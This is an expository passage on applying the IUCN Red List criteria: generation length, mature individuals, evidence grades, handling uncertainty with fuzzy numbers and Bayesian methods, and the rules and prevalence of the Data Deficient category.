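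A year later, the same mistake appeared in a study of 18 birds in India's Western Ghats, according to *An evolving IUCN Red List needs to be both innovative and rigorous* (2017), a Mongabay commentary from IUCN's side. The study proposed moving the black-and-orange flycatcher from Near Threatened to Vulnerable because it had 9,300 km² of suitable habitat. That is below the EOO limit of 20,000 km² but far above the AOO limit of 2,000 km². The commentary treats 9,300 km² as the most the bird could occupy. This is slightly imprecise, because converting a fine habitat map to 2 × 2 km cells usually increases the area. Even without that conversion, nearly four-fifths of the habitat would have to be empty for the bird to fall below the AOO limit.

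The Indian study also argued that too much protection is better than too little. The commentary replied that money for conservation is scarce, so exaggerating the risk to one species takes money from another. Both points are about how cautious to be, and neither justifies measuring one quantity and applying the limit for another.

### One time scale for mayflies and whales

For a mayfly with one generation a year, three generations is only three years, so criterion A's ten-year minimum applies. IUCN considers ten years the shortest period useful for conservation planning. For a whale with a generation length of 40 years, the period extends 120 years into the past but only 100 years into the future, because nobody can predict further ahead well enough.

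IUCN chose to measure decline over three generations rather than one or two because a decline over a shorter period is hard to tell from an ordinary fluctuation. Some critics would prefer one fixed period for all species, but Akçakaya and colleagues reply that this would understate the risk to long-lived species, which recover more slowly.

Measuring over the wrong period is one of the misuses that IUCN documents, and its own worked figures show how much it can matter. Biologists estimate a population at 20,000 in 1961 and 14,000 in 1981, and an assessor evaluates the species in 2001. The generation length is 20 years. A fall of 30 percent suggests Vulnerable, but it covers only one generation. If the population shrank at the same rate for all 60 years, the reduction was

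1 − (14,000 / 20,000)^(60/20) = 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%

and the species is Endangered. The assessor has to justify the constant rate, for example with evidence that hunters took the same share of the animals every year. If the decline began in 1961 and was over by 1981, 30 percent is the right figure. *Use and misuse of the IUCN red list criteria* (2006) took up errors of this kind in studies of climate change.

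With full data on survival and breeding, assessors calculate generation length as

G = Σ(x · lₓ · mₓ) / Σ(lₓ · mₓ)

where x is age, lₓ is the share of newborns that survive to that age and mₓ is the average number of offspring at that age. Few species have such data. A common approximation is the age at first breeding plus one divided by annual adult mortality. A bird that first breeds at four and loses 10 percent of its adults a year has a generation length of 4 + 1/0.1 = 14 years. The result is too high if older birds breed less or die faster.

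Hunting removes older animals, which lowers the average age of parents and so shortens the generation length. If hunting cut the generation length in the earlier example from 20 years to 12, the period would shrink to 36 years, the calculated decline would drop to 47 percent, and the species would be only Vulnerable. Hunting would make the species look safer, and the lower category might lead to more hunting. IUCN therefore requires assessors to use the generation length from before the disturbance.

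The three-generation rule is hardest to apply to trees, because some have generation lengths of more than 100 years and nobody has population figures from three centuries ago. IUCN acknowledges the difficulty and advises assessors that declines over the last 100 years are probably the most worth recording.

The decline also has to cover the whole species. In another of IUCN's examples, a marine animal has three subpopulations:

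| Subpopulation | Three generations ago | Now | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 10,000 | 6,290 | 37% |
| Atlantic | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0% |
| Indian Ocean | 25,000 | 1,600 | 94% |
| Total | 43,000 | 15,890 | 63% |

The true loss is 63 percent, which makes the species Endangered. A simple average of the three declines is 44 percent, which would make it Vulnerable, but that average isn't weighted for the fact that most of the animals used to live in the Indian Ocean.

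### Who counts as a mature individual

The population limits are the same for every species, so the definition of what assessors count has to reflect differences in biology. Juveniles, animals past breeding age, and plants too thinly scattered to fertilise one another do not count as mature individuals. For a population that fluctuates, the assessor uses a figure well below the average.

IUCN gives the example of a species with 100 breeding males and 500 breeding females. If the species is strictly monogamous, only 100 pairs can form, and the count of mature individuals may be as low as 200. If another 400 males could have bred that year but did not, the count is 1,000. Under criterion D, 200 mature individuals make a species Endangered, while 1,000 are just too many for it to qualify as Vulnerable.

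Other organisms need conventions that are closer to guesswork. For ants and social bees, IUCN suggests multiplying the number of queens by ten, to account for the queens that could replace them, and then by two, to account for the males. For fungi that grow underground, an assessor may count each visible fruiting body as ten individuals, provided the fruiting bodies are at least ten metres apart. These conventions let assessors apply the same limit to insects and mammals, but it is much less certain that 250 "mature individuals" of each are in equal danger.

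Assessors can also overestimate a population by multiplying the density in occupied cells by the EOO instead of the AOO. The shrub from the previous section has an EOO of 1,800 km² and an AOO of 88 km². Suppose botanists find an average of 20 plants per km² in the occupied cells, and half of them are mature. Multiplying by the AOO gives 880 mature individuals, few enough for Vulnerable under D1, but multiplying by the EOO gives 18,000, too many for C or D.

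### Five grades of evidence

Assessors also have to record how they know each number. IUCN distinguishes five kinds of evidence and ranks them by strength, with "estimated" and "projected" ranked equally.

| Grade | What it rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Direct, well-documented observation | A census of all known mature individuals |
| Estimated | A calculation from a sample or index, with stated assumptions | Counts of singing males on sample routes, converted to a total using the sex ratio |
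| Projected | An estimate extended into the future or to other places | A trend from past censuses, continued for another generation |
| Inferred | Indirect evidence in the same kind of units | A population decline worked out from falling catches, without data on fishing effort |
| Suspected | Evidence in different units, or circumstantial evidence | A percentage decline worked out from worsening habitat or the spread of a disease |

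The grade of evidence depends on the conclusion as well as the data. If satellite images show that a forest is shrinking, the loss of forest is classed as "estimated". If the assessor concludes from this loss that a species' area of occupancy (AOO) is shrinking, that decline is "inferred". If the assessor then puts a percentage on the fall in the species' population, that figure is only "suspected".

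For each criterion, IUCN sets a minimum grade:

| Criterion | Quantity | Minimum grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | Population reduction | Suspected |
| B | EOO and AOO | Estimated |
| B, condition (b) | Continuing decline | Inferred |
| C and D | Number of mature individuals | Estimated |
| C1 | Rate of continuing decline | Estimated |
| C2 | Continuing decline in mature individuals | Inferred |
| C2a(i) | Size of largest subpopulation | Estimated |
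| E | Probability of extinction | Estimated |

If the evidence is below the minimum, the species does not meet the criterion, whatever the figure. Observed, estimated and projected figures all meet the minimum for every test in the table, so the differences among them affect only what the assessor records.

#### A steep enough decline on too little evidence

A hypothetical bird lives only in old forest and has a generation length of five years. Researchers have counted the birds only once, and they estimated that there were 2,000 mature individuals. Satellite images show that 22 percent of the forest has disappeared in the past ten years, and logging continues.

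If the birds declined as much as their forest, they pass the C1 threshold for Endangered, which is a 20 percent decline in two generations. But C1 requires an estimated decline, and the assessor has only inferred this one from the loss of habitat. The assessor can still use C2, which accepts an inferred decline and sets no minimum rate. Under C2, the species is Endangered if all the birds belong to one subpopulation (C2a(ii)), but only Vulnerable if they live in three isolated subpopulations, the largest with 900 birds (C2a(i)). If a second survey confirmed the 22 percent decline, the species would be Endangered under C1 in either case.

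The minimum grades seem sensible given the thresholds. C1 applies to declines as small as 10 percent, and a rough guess could easily be wrong by that much. Criterion A allows the weakest evidence but requires a decline of at least 30 percent, which leaves more room for error.

Assessors sometimes have to estimate population loss from habitat loss. IUCN suggests that if loggers have cleared 70 percent of a forest species' range in five years, an assessor might reasonably suspect that its population has fallen by 50 percent over ten years and list it as Endangered A2c. (The final letter gives the type of evidence: *a* for direct observation, *b* for an index of abundance, *c* for range or habitat, *d* for exploitation, and *e* for introduced species, disease or pollution.) There is no formula for converting habitat loss into population loss. A population can shrink faster than its habitat,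 for example if explosives destroy a reef fish's spawning grounds.

When population counts and habitat data disagree about past decline, the counts take priority if they are adequate. A species that has lost 60 percent of its habitat but only 30 percent of its numbers is Vulnerable under A2. If its numbers are likely to fall later to match the habitat loss, the assessor should also consider Endangered under A3 or A4. For an animal that is hard to see, tracks or droppings may show the trend more reliably than direct counts.

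Even IUCN's guidelines do not always clearly separate estimates from informed guesses. One of their examples is a bird known from two specimens collected in 1851, a sighting in 1905 and a report of three birds in 1972. IUCN considers it "safe to estimate" that fewer than 50 mature individuals survive, because bird watchers visit the area and would otherwise have seen more of them. It therefore lists the species as Critically Endangered under criterion D, which does not accept an inferred number. The conclusion is plausible, but it is not based on a sample or a calculation. On an island without bird watchers, the same records would be almost no evidence of how many birds were left.

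## From uncertain numbers to a single category

A number can meet IUCN's minimum grade of evidence and still be far from the true value. Suppose surveyors estimate that a declining bird species has 2,400 mature individuals, but know only that there are between 1,500 and 4,000. The estimate is just below the limit of 2,500 for Endangered under criterion C, but most of the range is above it. If the assessor enters only the estimate, readers of the Red List won't know how close the decision was.

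IUCN therefore advises assessors to give each uncertain quantity a best estimate and a *plausible range* with a lower and an upper bound. They apply the criteria to these ranges without changing the thresholds, and the result is often a range of categories. They then choose one category for the list and record the full range of categories in the documentation.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

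IUCN separates natural variability, vague terms and measurement error, because each needs a different remedy.

Natural variability is real variation between places or years. Marine turtles mature at different ages in different places, so even perfect data would not give one true age at maturity for a whole species, and the assessor needs a single figure that represents the spread well. Under criterion A, the plausible range also excludes ordinary year-to-year fluctuations. The criterion concerns the population reduction over one particular period, so the range should reflect only the assessor's uncertainty about that reduction.

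Vague terms can lead assessors to different answers even when they agree on the facts. For example, two assessors may count different numbers of locations on the same map. Clearer definitions, rather than more fieldwork, help with this problem. IUCN has tightened many of its definitions, but it accepts that making some terms fully exact would mean giving up rules that fit every kind of organism.

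Measurement error is often the largest of the three sources of uncertainty. More data usually reduce it, unless the method is weak. A poor method for estimating natural mortality, for example, can produce the same wrong figure however often biologists repeat it.

### Setting the range

An assessor can base the range on statistics, one expert's opinion or the consensus of a group, but must state and justify the method. For a statistical range, IUCN suggests a 90 percent interval. The best estimate can itself be a range if no single value stands out.

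Some ranges come from the definitions. When estimating area of occupancy, for example, an assessor may include places with suitable habitat where nobody has recorded the species. IUCN allows these inferred sites to raise only the upper bound, so confirmed records still set the lower bound.

Others come from not knowing what happened between surveys. For the population in the previous section that fell from 20,000 in 1961 to 14,000 in 1981, four assumed patterns of decline give four different losses over the three generations from 1941 to 2001:

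| Assumed pattern | Population in 1941 | Population in 2001 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline only between the two surveys | 20,000 | 14,000 | 30% |
| Same percentage lost every year | 28,571 | 9,800 | 66% |
| Same number lost every year (300) | 26,000 | 8,000 | 69% |
| Percentage lost doubles each generation (15, 30, 60) | 23,529 | 5,600 | 76% |

If the assessor has no grounds for choosing among the four patterns, they enter the reduction as 30 to 76 percent, which could be either Vulnerable or Endangered under A2. If only the two middle patterns are plausible, the range is 66 to 69 percent and the species is clearly Endangered. Knowing how hunters or loggers behaved can therefore narrow the range more than another count would.

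In practice, assessors set the bounds mostly by judgement. *Uncertainty in classifying endangered species* (2020), a blog post about the method's use, notes that academics like to argue over 90 or 95 percent intervals, while almost no species has enough data to calculate either. Some assessors would rather not think about uncertainty at all. The post adds that assessors using a related method, for judging whether a species is already extinct, seem to give narrower bounds than is prudent. If they do the same with population figures, the ranges of categories will also be too narrow, and no later step in the procedure can correct that.

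### Carrying ranges through the rules

*Assessment of threat and conservation priorities under realistic levels of uncertainty* (Todd and Burgman, 1998) warned that single estimates give an unreliable status for poorly known species, and proposed using ranges of values instead. Two years later, the criteria still had no specific guidance on uncertain data. *Making consistent IUCN classifications under uncertainty* (Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues, 2000) argued that assessors with different attitudes to risk could therefore place the same species in different categories. Its method takes uncertain inputs and returns one category or a range of categories, without changing IUCN's rules or thresholds. IUCN's guidelines have included this method since 2001, according to the 2026 review by Akçakaya and colleagues.

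The inputs are *fuzzy numbers*. The National Academies' fisheries report *Uncertainty in Stock Assessment Methods and Models* describes a fuzzy number as a stack of intervals. The widest interval, at the bottom, contains every plausible value, and the intervals above it narrow towards the best estimate at the top. A lower bound, a best estimate and an upper bound form a triangle, or a trapezoid if the best estimate is itself a range.

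The statement "the population has fallen by at least 50 percent" is true if the plausible range for the decline is 55 to 70 percent, and false if the range is 10 to 40 percent. If the range is 10 to 70 percent, the statement could be true or false, and the assessor keeps both possibilities open.

Two statements joined by "and" are certainly true together if both are certainly true, and certainly false if either is certainly false. If they are joined by "or", the combination is certainly true if either is certainly true, and certainly false if both are certainly false. In every other case the answer stays open. For example, Criterion B requires two conditions besides a small area. If a plant's area of occupancy is certainly below the limit and its habitat is certainly declining, but the assessor is unsure about every other condition, B stays open. The five criteria are joined by "or", so a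 species that certainly meets D still qualifies even if the result under A is open.

Fuzzy numbers allow degrees between true and false. RAMAS, which makes software for the method, lets an assessor give the statement "extreme fluctuations" any truth value from 0 to 1. The arithmetic is standard, but *Using fuzzy intervals to represent measurement error and scientific uncertainty* (1999), a conference paper on the same approach, reports that comparisons and logical operations needed non-traditional definitions.

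Uncertainty about a species can also leave a gap between its possible categories. Suppose the plant above occupies 300 km² in many locations, and nobody knows whether its numbers fluctuate extremely. It is Endangered if they do, but otherwise it meets only one of the conditions and is Near Threatened at most. IUCN tells assessors to record the range as EN–NT and choose the most plausible category. It also allows them to choose Vulnerable, which is an odd compromise because the plant would not qualify as Vulnerable in either case.

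Regan, Colyvan and Burgman argued in *A Proposal for Fuzzy International Union for the Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Categories and Criteria* that words such as "endangered" are vague by nature, and that the categories should therefore be fuzzy, with species belonging to them by degree. This would soften the sharp line at each threshold. But an agency deciding whether to ban trade in a species eventually needs a yes or a no, and fuzzy categories only postpone that decision.

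### A worked example

A hypothetical lizard species had between 1,000 and 2,000 mature individuals three generations ago, with a best estimate of 1,500. It now has between 600 and 900, with a best estimate of 750. The decline has stopped, but nobody understands its cause, so A2 applies rather than the more lenient A1.

The smallest plausible reduction combines the lowest past figure with the highest present one, and the largest does the opposite:

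smallest = 1 − 900/1,000 = 10%

best = 1 − 750/1,500 = 50%

largest = 1 − 600/2,000 = 70%

Under A2 alone, with its thresholds of 30, 50 and 80 percent, the lizard could be anything from not threatened to Endangered.

The result under criterion D is much less uncertain. Every figure from 600 to 900 is below the Vulnerable limit of 1,000 and above the Endangered limit of 250, so the lizard is Vulnerable under D1 whichever figure is right. Criterion C does not apply because the decline is over. Suppose the lizard's geographic range is too large for B and nobody has built a model for E. The most severe result counts, so Vulnerable under D replaces "not threatened" at the lower end of the A2 result, and the overall result is VU–EN.

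This calculation assumes that the errors in the two counts are unrelated. If the same surveyors used the same method both times and missed a similar share of the lizards, both figures will be high or both will be low. The reduction then lies between 1 − 600/1,000 = 40 percent and 1 − 900/2,000 = 55 percent, and the lizard qualifies as threatened under A2 alone.

The National Academies' report lists this growth of ranges as a drawback of interval arithmetic. If the two population ranges are 90 percent intervals with independent errors, the chance that both true populations lie beyond the end points that give the 70 percent reduction is 1 in 400. If the errors also follow bell curves, a 90 percent interval for the reduction runs from about 22 to 65 percent. The report also describes it as a paradox that the method is used because the exact value is unknown, yet treats the two end points as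 exact.

### Dispute tolerance and risk tolerance

To get from VU–EN to one category, the assessor needs two settings, which reflect attitudes and not facts about lizards.

*Dispute tolerance* determines how much of the plausible range the assessor leaves out. At 0 the whole range stays in. Raising it is like cutting the stack of intervals at a higher level and keeping only the part above the cut. For the lizard, with triangular numbers:

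| Level of the cut | Past population | Present population | Reduction | A2 alone | With D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000–2,000 | 600–900 | 10–70% | Not threatened to EN | VU–EN |
| 0.5 | 1,250–1,750 | 675–825 | 34–61% | VU–EN | VU–EN |
| 1 | 1,500 | 750 | 50% | EN | EN |

Trimming can make sense, for example if one expert's extreme figure reflects a bias. But it also makes the data look better than they are, and IUCN recommends a low setting, in most cases as low as 0.

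*Risk tolerance* determines how cautiously the assessor chooses within the range that remains. An assessor with a low risk tolerance takes a precautionary attitude, listing a species as threatened unless it is very probably safe, while one with a high risk tolerance takes an evidentiary attitude, listing it only on strong evidence of danger. In 2001, IUCN told assessors to resist the evidentiary attitude and be "precautionary but realistic". Under its current guidelines, this means a risk tolerance slightly below the middle, perhaps 0.40 to 0.49. The recommended software originally had its settings at the mid-point, and IUCN required anyone who changed them to justify the change fully, especially if it was towards less precaution.

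The setting should be the same for every species on the global list. An assessor may not lower it because a species has great ecological value or raise it because a species would be expensive to save. IUCN leaves those considerations to whoever sets conservation priorities. National agencies that use the same software can choose their own setting. An AI developer whose product launch depends on an uncertain test result would face a similar temptation to adjust the setting, which is a good reason to fix it before anyone sees the result.

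Attitudes to uncertainty have affected assessments in practice. In *Overfishing and climate change elevate extinction risk of endemic sharks and rays*, Pollom, Cheok and colleagues (2024) assessed 70 species found only in the southwest Indian Ocean and neighbouring waters. They write that early doubts about applying the criteria to exploited marine fish had led to an evidentiary attitude in earlier assessments, and that later research did not support those doubts. They therefore took a more precautionary approach. Taking each species' life history into account, they treated known or suspected fishing that overlapped with the depths and places where it lives as evidence of risk.

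They also tried to keep the consequences of a listing out of the assessment. Listing a species as threatened might lead to limits on a fishery, and moving it to a safer category might end a ban on keeping the fish. An assessor thinking about either outcome can easily find a reason to prefer one end of a wide range.

### Two pieces of advice that do not quite agree

IUCN advises a risk tolerance near the middle of the scale. It also says that when the plausible values qualify a species for two or more threatened categories, the precautionary approach is to list it in the highest one. Always doing this amounts to a risk tolerance of 0, because only the most threatening plausible value then affects the listing.

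A simplified scale, which is not the software's own algorithm, shows how far apart the two can be. It places the most threatening reduction at 0, the best estimate at 0.5 and the least threatening reduction at 1, and is linear between those points. For the lizard, a setting of 0.40 gives a reduction of 54 percent, and 0.49 gives 50.4 percent. Both settings make it Endangered, as does the rule about the higher category.

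Suppose a second lizard has a plausible population reduction of 32 to 52 percent, with a best estimate of 36 percent. At a risk tolerance of 0.40, the scale gives 39 percent, which is Vulnerable. The higher category in the range is Endangered, and the assessor would have to lower the risk tolerance to about 0.06 for the scale to give that result.

The exact setting can decide the category even within IUCN's recommended band. If the best estimate for the first lizard's present population were 760 instead of 750, the best estimate of the reduction would be 49.3 percent. A setting of 0.40 would then give a reduction of 53.5 percent and a category of Endangered, while 0.49 would give 49.7 percent and Vulnerable.

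IUCN limits the conflict in two ways. It advises choosing the higher category only after the assessor has excluded extreme or unlikely values, and it warns against reasoning from the worst case. But a dispute tolerance of 0 keeps the extremes of the assessors' plausible ranges, so the advice works only if those ranges are already fairly narrow. Assessors can partly achieve this by using a 90 percent interval, but not by using an expert's loose guess at the highest and lowest possible figures.

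Under the 2001 rules, which were clearer on this point, assessors were to take the highest category only if the range covered several threatened categories and the software indicated no preferred one. This instruction was a tie-breaker, so it is compatible with a near-middle setting, and the current guidelines seem best read the same way. If assessors always took the higher category, a species could move up merely because someone widened its uncertainty range. People who wanted it protected would have little reason to commission a better survey, since a narrower range could only keep the category the same or lower it, unless the new figures were worse than anyone had thought plausible.

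The 2001 rules also required assessors to list a species as Near Threatened if the software's preferred category was Least Concern but the plausible range extended into the threatened categories. Assessors had to record which criteria the species might meet.

### Publishing the range

The public listing shows only one category, so a species listed as Endangered on excellent data looks the same as one listed as Endangered that could equally well be Vulnerable. IUCN admits that this makes listings harder to interpret. The range of possible categories and the assessor's attitudes to uncertainty belong in the documentation, where anyone who wants to challenge the listing can find them.

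In 2001 IUCN suggested a notation that carries more of this information. "EN (CR–VU)" means that the method indicated Endangered as the preferred category within a range from Critically Endangered to Vulnerable. "CR* (CR–VU)" means that the method indicated no preference and the assessor took the highest category as a precaution. In this notation the first lizard would be "EN (EN–VU)". The notation is short, and it shows whether the assessor chose the category based on the evidence or as a precaution.

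The 1999 conference paper went further and called the last step, from a range to a single category, unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. That is probably right for a scientist comparing species, but a trigger rule needs a single category because its consequences have to follow from a definite result. If the assessment stopped at "EN–VU" (Endangered to Vulnerable), someone would still have to turn that range into a decision, and might do so in private without recording the setting they used.

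By 2020 IUCN's assessment database included a module that reproduced the algorithm, but its use was optional. The 2020 post describes Akçakaya's efforts to make it compulsory and says assessors would first need much more specific guidance on setting bounds for each quantity.

### The case for probabilities

Many readers will want to know how probable each category is. Fuzzy numbers do not show this, but a Bayesian analysis can. The analyst starts with a probability for each possible value, updates those probabilities with data, and then adds up the probabilities of all the values that fall within a category.

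If we again treat the population ranges as 90 percent intervals with independent, bell-shaped errors, the first lizard has about a 50 percent chance of being Endangered under A2 alone, a 40 percent chance of being Vulnerable and a 10 percent chance of not being threatened. With criterion D included, the chances of Endangered and Vulnerable are almost exactly 50 percent each. These probabilities are much more informative than the range "VU–EN".

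The calculation works because the threatened categories are nested, each including the more severe ones. Colyvan, Burgman and colleagues (1999), in *The treatment of uncertainty and the structure of the IUCN threatened species*, categories, showed why this matters with an Australian herb, *Gentiana wingecarribiensis*. A botanist had stated how strongly he believed in different rates of decline:

| Decline | Degree of belief |
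|---|---|
| More than 80% | 0.20 |
| 50–80% | 0.35 |
| 20–50% | 0.25 |
| 0–20% | 0.20 |

Suppose an assessor accepts any statement with a degree of belief above 0.5. No single band reaches that level, so if the categories were mutually exclusive, the herb would not count as threatened. But the belief that it declined by at least 50 percent is 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55, which makes it Endangered. Choosing the band with the highest degree of belief can also mislead. If the belief were 0.40 for the Vulnerable band and 0.05 for the band below it, this method would classify the herb as Vulnerable, even though the belief in a decline of at least 50 percent would still be 0.55.

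The cut-off of 0.5 reflects an attitude to risk. Colyvan and colleagues mention an alternative rule under which a species is listed as Critically Endangered unless the assessor is more than 90 percent certain that it does not belong there. Someone still has to choose the cut-off, although probabilities make that choice easier to understand.

Bayesian models can also combine different kinds of data. *Quantifying Conservation Concern* describes one that uses both maps of breeding territories and records of ringed birds to estimate trends for the lapwing, a wading bird. Its estimates were more precise than those from the models previously used to raise alerts about declining birds.

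In 2010 Newton proposed a Bayesian belief network for the Red List criteria, a model in which the probability of each result depends on the quantities that feed into it. He found that its results differed from those of the fuzzy method, most importantly that the two methods put some species with uncertain data in different categories. Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues (2012), in *IUCN classifications under uncertainty*, replied that the fuzzy results were the ones consistent with IUCN's criteria and guidelines. They agreed that Bayesian networks might be useful, but said that applying them to real assessments would require an explicit and objective way to assign likelihoods from uncertain data.

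The reply settles which method follows IUCN's rules, but not which one better identifies species in danger. The demand for objectivity also applies to the fuzzy method, whose bounds often come from an expert's opinion. Still, an expert who can defend a lowest and a highest figure may have no basis for saying how probable each value in between is. A Bayesian model needs those probabilities, and the modeller has to assume them if the data do not supply them.

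Where there are long series of data, Bayesian tools are already part of Red List work. Sherley, Winker and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating IUCN Red List population reduction*, applied one called JARA to sharks of the open ocean and obtained population changes over three generations, with their uncertainty. In the Indian Ocean study, Pollom and colleagues used it to analyse trends from catch surveys. The model assumes that a population grows or shrinks by a rate that varies from year to year around an average:

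log(abundance next year) = log(abundance this year) + rate of change

The method allows separately for error in the surveys and produces possible population histories that fit the data, 30,000 in this case. An analyst can compare the decline in each history with the thresholds of criterion A and count how many histories fall into each category. The main source of long-term data, research trawls off South Africa, covered 17 of the 70 species.

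## When the data are too poor to decide

Pollom and colleagues listed almost a quarter of the 70 sharks and rays in the Indian Ocean study as Data Deficient (DD) because they could not tell whether these species were Critically Endangered, of Least Concern or somewhere in between. Red List assessors use this category as a last resort, when neither the choice of five criteria nor the use of ranges lets them assign a risk category.

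### The rule

An assessor may list a species as DD only after considering all five criteria. The assessor must document the available data and the sources of uncertainty, and explain why each criterion could not be applied. Under the 2019 IUCN guidelines, a species counts as Not Evaluated (NE) if the assessor left out even one criterion. The shrub in the shrinking forest, for example, could not be DD, because criterion B gives a result without a count of plants.

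Uncertainty about which category applies justifies DD only if the range of plausible categories is wide enough. An assessor can use DD if both Least Concern and Critically Endangered are plausible, but not if the range runs from Near Threatened into the threatened categories, because the assessor then knows that the species is at least close to being threatened. In that case the assessor must pick the most plausible category or, if none stands out, choose one based on their risk tolerance. An assessor who cannot decide on a risk tolerance takes the middle category.

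IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025) word the test a little more tightly, reserving DD for species where every category from Least Concern to Critically Endangered is *equally* plausible. They also cover ranges that start at Least Concern but stop short of Critically Endangered. Together the two versions give these results:

| Plausible categories | Listing |
|---|---|
| LC to CR, all equally plausible | DD |
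| LC and VU, equally plausible | NT |
| LC, VU and EN, all equally plausible | NT or VU |
| LC to EN, with a best estimate of VU or EN | The best estimate |
| NT to CR | The most plausible category, but not DD |

The boundary can stop a species from counting as threatened because biologists know less about it. Suppose a frog has a stable population and a large range, so that only criterion D matters. If there are between 40 and 1,500 mature individuals, the plausible categories run from Critically Endangered to Near Threatened, and the assessor must choose one. If there is no best estimate, the middle of that range is Vulnerable or Endangered. If the upper bound were 5,000, Least Concern would also be plausible, and the frog could be listed as DD, which doesn't count as threatened, even though there may still be only 40 mature individuals.

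Anyone who would lose money if a species were listed as threatened therefore has a reason to play up the uncertainty, and an equivalent status for AI models would give developers the same reason. The tighter wording helps somewhat, since it seems to rule out DD whenever one category is clearly more plausible than the rest, however wide the bounds are.

### Data Deficient and Not Evaluated

Neither DD nor NE is an estimate of extinction risk, and IUCN warns against treating species with either label as if they were not threatened.

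Most of the world's species are NE. According to *Identifying hotspots of faunal data deficiency to direct urgent research and monitoring*, assessors have covered only 8 percent of described species. Even a common, well-studied beetle is NE until someone applies the criteria to it. The official definition of DD, which the National Red List website reproduces, also allows for a species whose biology is well known but whose abundance or distribution is not.

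A Data Deficient listing comes with a record of what is missing for each criterion, so a biologist who wants to resolve it knows what to look for.

### When the gap has a known explanation

IUCN lets assessors add either or both of two tags to a DD listing, though most DD species need neither. According to Akçakaya and colleagues, the guidelines have distinguished types of DD species since 2008.

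The tag "unknown provenance" is for species known only from specimens with little or no information about where they came from. IUCN's example is a hypothetical hummingbird known from one skin bought in Bogotá in the 1900s. Some skins sold there came from as far away as Ecuador, so nobody knows where the bird lived. Without a locality, assessors cannot measure its range under B or D2, infer a decline from habitat loss under A, or count or model its population under C, D1 and E.

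The other tag, "taxonomic uncertainty explains lack of information", is for cases where the species may not exist. In another of IUCN's examples, collectors took one specimen of a bird in Borneo in the early 1900s and another in Sumatra in the 1930s, and there were further reports from Brunei in 1992. The specimens might be hybrids or a rare colour form of another bird, which would explain why there are so few, or they might belong to a real species that depends on a rare habitat.

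Doubt about whether something is a species does not by itself justify DD. The assessor must either accept it as a species and apply the criteria, or leave it off the list. Otherwise, taxonomic disputes would appear in the statistics as missing data about extinction risk.

### Why IUCN discourages it

IUCN discourages liberal use of the Data Deficient (DD) category and suggests ways to avoid it, because assessors can often use indirect evidence, such as habitat loss, to place a poorly known species in another category.

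If there are data from only one part of a species' range, the assessor can derive lower and upper bounds from several plausible assumptions about how well that part represents the rest. If the distant past is too uncertain, criterion A4 can help, because its period covers both past and future. For a fish with a generation length of 20 years, A2 requires an estimate of the decline over the past 60 years. Under A4, the assessor could instead use the past 30 years and the next 30, where the uncertainty may be smaller.

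Not all assessors go to this trouble. Mike Hoffmann, a senior scientist with IUCN's Species Survival Commission, told Undark (2016) that DD had tended to be "a bit of a dumping ground". An assessor who worries about understating the danger with Least Concern, or raising a false alarm with Vulnerable, can choose DD to avoid both. But the other categories already allow for uncertainty, and Hoffmann thought DD should be used only where the gap in knowledge was very broad.

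The record for birds suggests that he had a point. Cazalis, Santini and colleagues report in *Prioritizing the reassessment of data deficient species on the IUCN Red List* that only 47 bird species, or 0.4 percent, were DD in 2022. Birds are popular, so there are more data on them, but ornithologists have also made systematic use of indirect evidence. New fieldwork may be the only way to classify the birds that are still DD. In many other groups, assessors could probably classify some DD species using existing information.

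### How common it is

In 2022, 20,469 species were DD, 14 percent of all those assessed. The share varied widely between groups. Apart from the birds, these figures cover the species that Cazalis and colleagues selected for their analysis:

| Group | Data Deficient |
|---|---|
| Birds | 0.4% |
| Reptiles | 13% |
| Mammals | 14% |
| Amphibians | 15% |
| Fishes | 19% |
| Dragonflies and damselflies | 29% |

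Claerhoudt (2026) gives newer figures in *The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law*. DD species make up 17 percent of assessed animals, 8 percent of plants and 22 percent of fungi. In total, 22,748 of the 172,602 assessed species are DD, or just over 13 percent. That is more species than in 2022 but a slightly smaller share of the list.

Akçakaya and colleagues report that the share of assessed species listed as Data Deficient (DD) rose at first but has been falling for the past decade. They think the decline is probably due to better data and clearer guidance on when to use the category. The growth in plant assessments may also have contributed, because plants are listed as DD about half as often as animals.

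For some groups, the improvement is clearly real. Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues (2023), in *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats*, found that the DD share of amphibians fell from 22.5 percent in the 2004 global assessment to 11.3 percent in the second, which ended in 2022. The fall came from new information, even though the second assessment added 2,286 species.

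The species that remain DD still make the totals uncertain. Luedtke and colleagues estimate that 40.7 percent of amphibian species are threatened. That figure excludes the roughly 900 DD species, which amounts to assuming that they are threatened at the same rate as the rest. If none of them were threatened, the share would be about 36 percent, and if all were, about 47 percent.

### Are these species in more danger than others?

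Rare species are harder to find, so a shortage of data may itself be a sign of rarity. But some species lack data only because they live in deep water or in a region that few biologists visit.

Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022), in *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened*, used machine learning to estimate how many Data Deficient (DD) species are threatened. They trained a classifier on 28,363 species that already had a risk category, so that it could separate the threatened ones from the others. Its inputs came from a pool of more than 400 possible predictors, including the size of a species' range, its taxonomic group, and the climate, land use and other pressures within its range. They then applied the classifier to 7,699 DD species for which IUCN had range maps.

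The classifier labelled 4,336 of them, or 56 percent, as threatened. Among species with a known category, 28 percent were threatened. The classifier labelled 960 of the 1,130 DD amphibians, or 85 percent, as threatened. It did the same for more than half of the DD mammals, reptiles and insects and about 40 percent of the ray-finned fishes, but only 26 percent of the sharks and rays.

Borgelt and colleagues had set aside a quarter of the species with known categories to test the classifier, and it was right about 85 percent of them. IUCN agreed with its "threatened" labels for only 60 percent of marine species and 67 percent of the rest, whereas its "not threatened" labels were right 92 to 93 percent of the time. Borgelt and colleagues concluded that the classifier was more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it.

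A smaller test is more informative, because it used species that really had been DD. After Borgelt and colleagues had trained the classifier, IUCN published an update in which 123 formerly DD species received a category. These are the combined results for marine and other species:

| | IUCN: threatened | IUCN: not threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: threatened | 48 | 15 |
| Classifier: not threatened | 14 | 46 |

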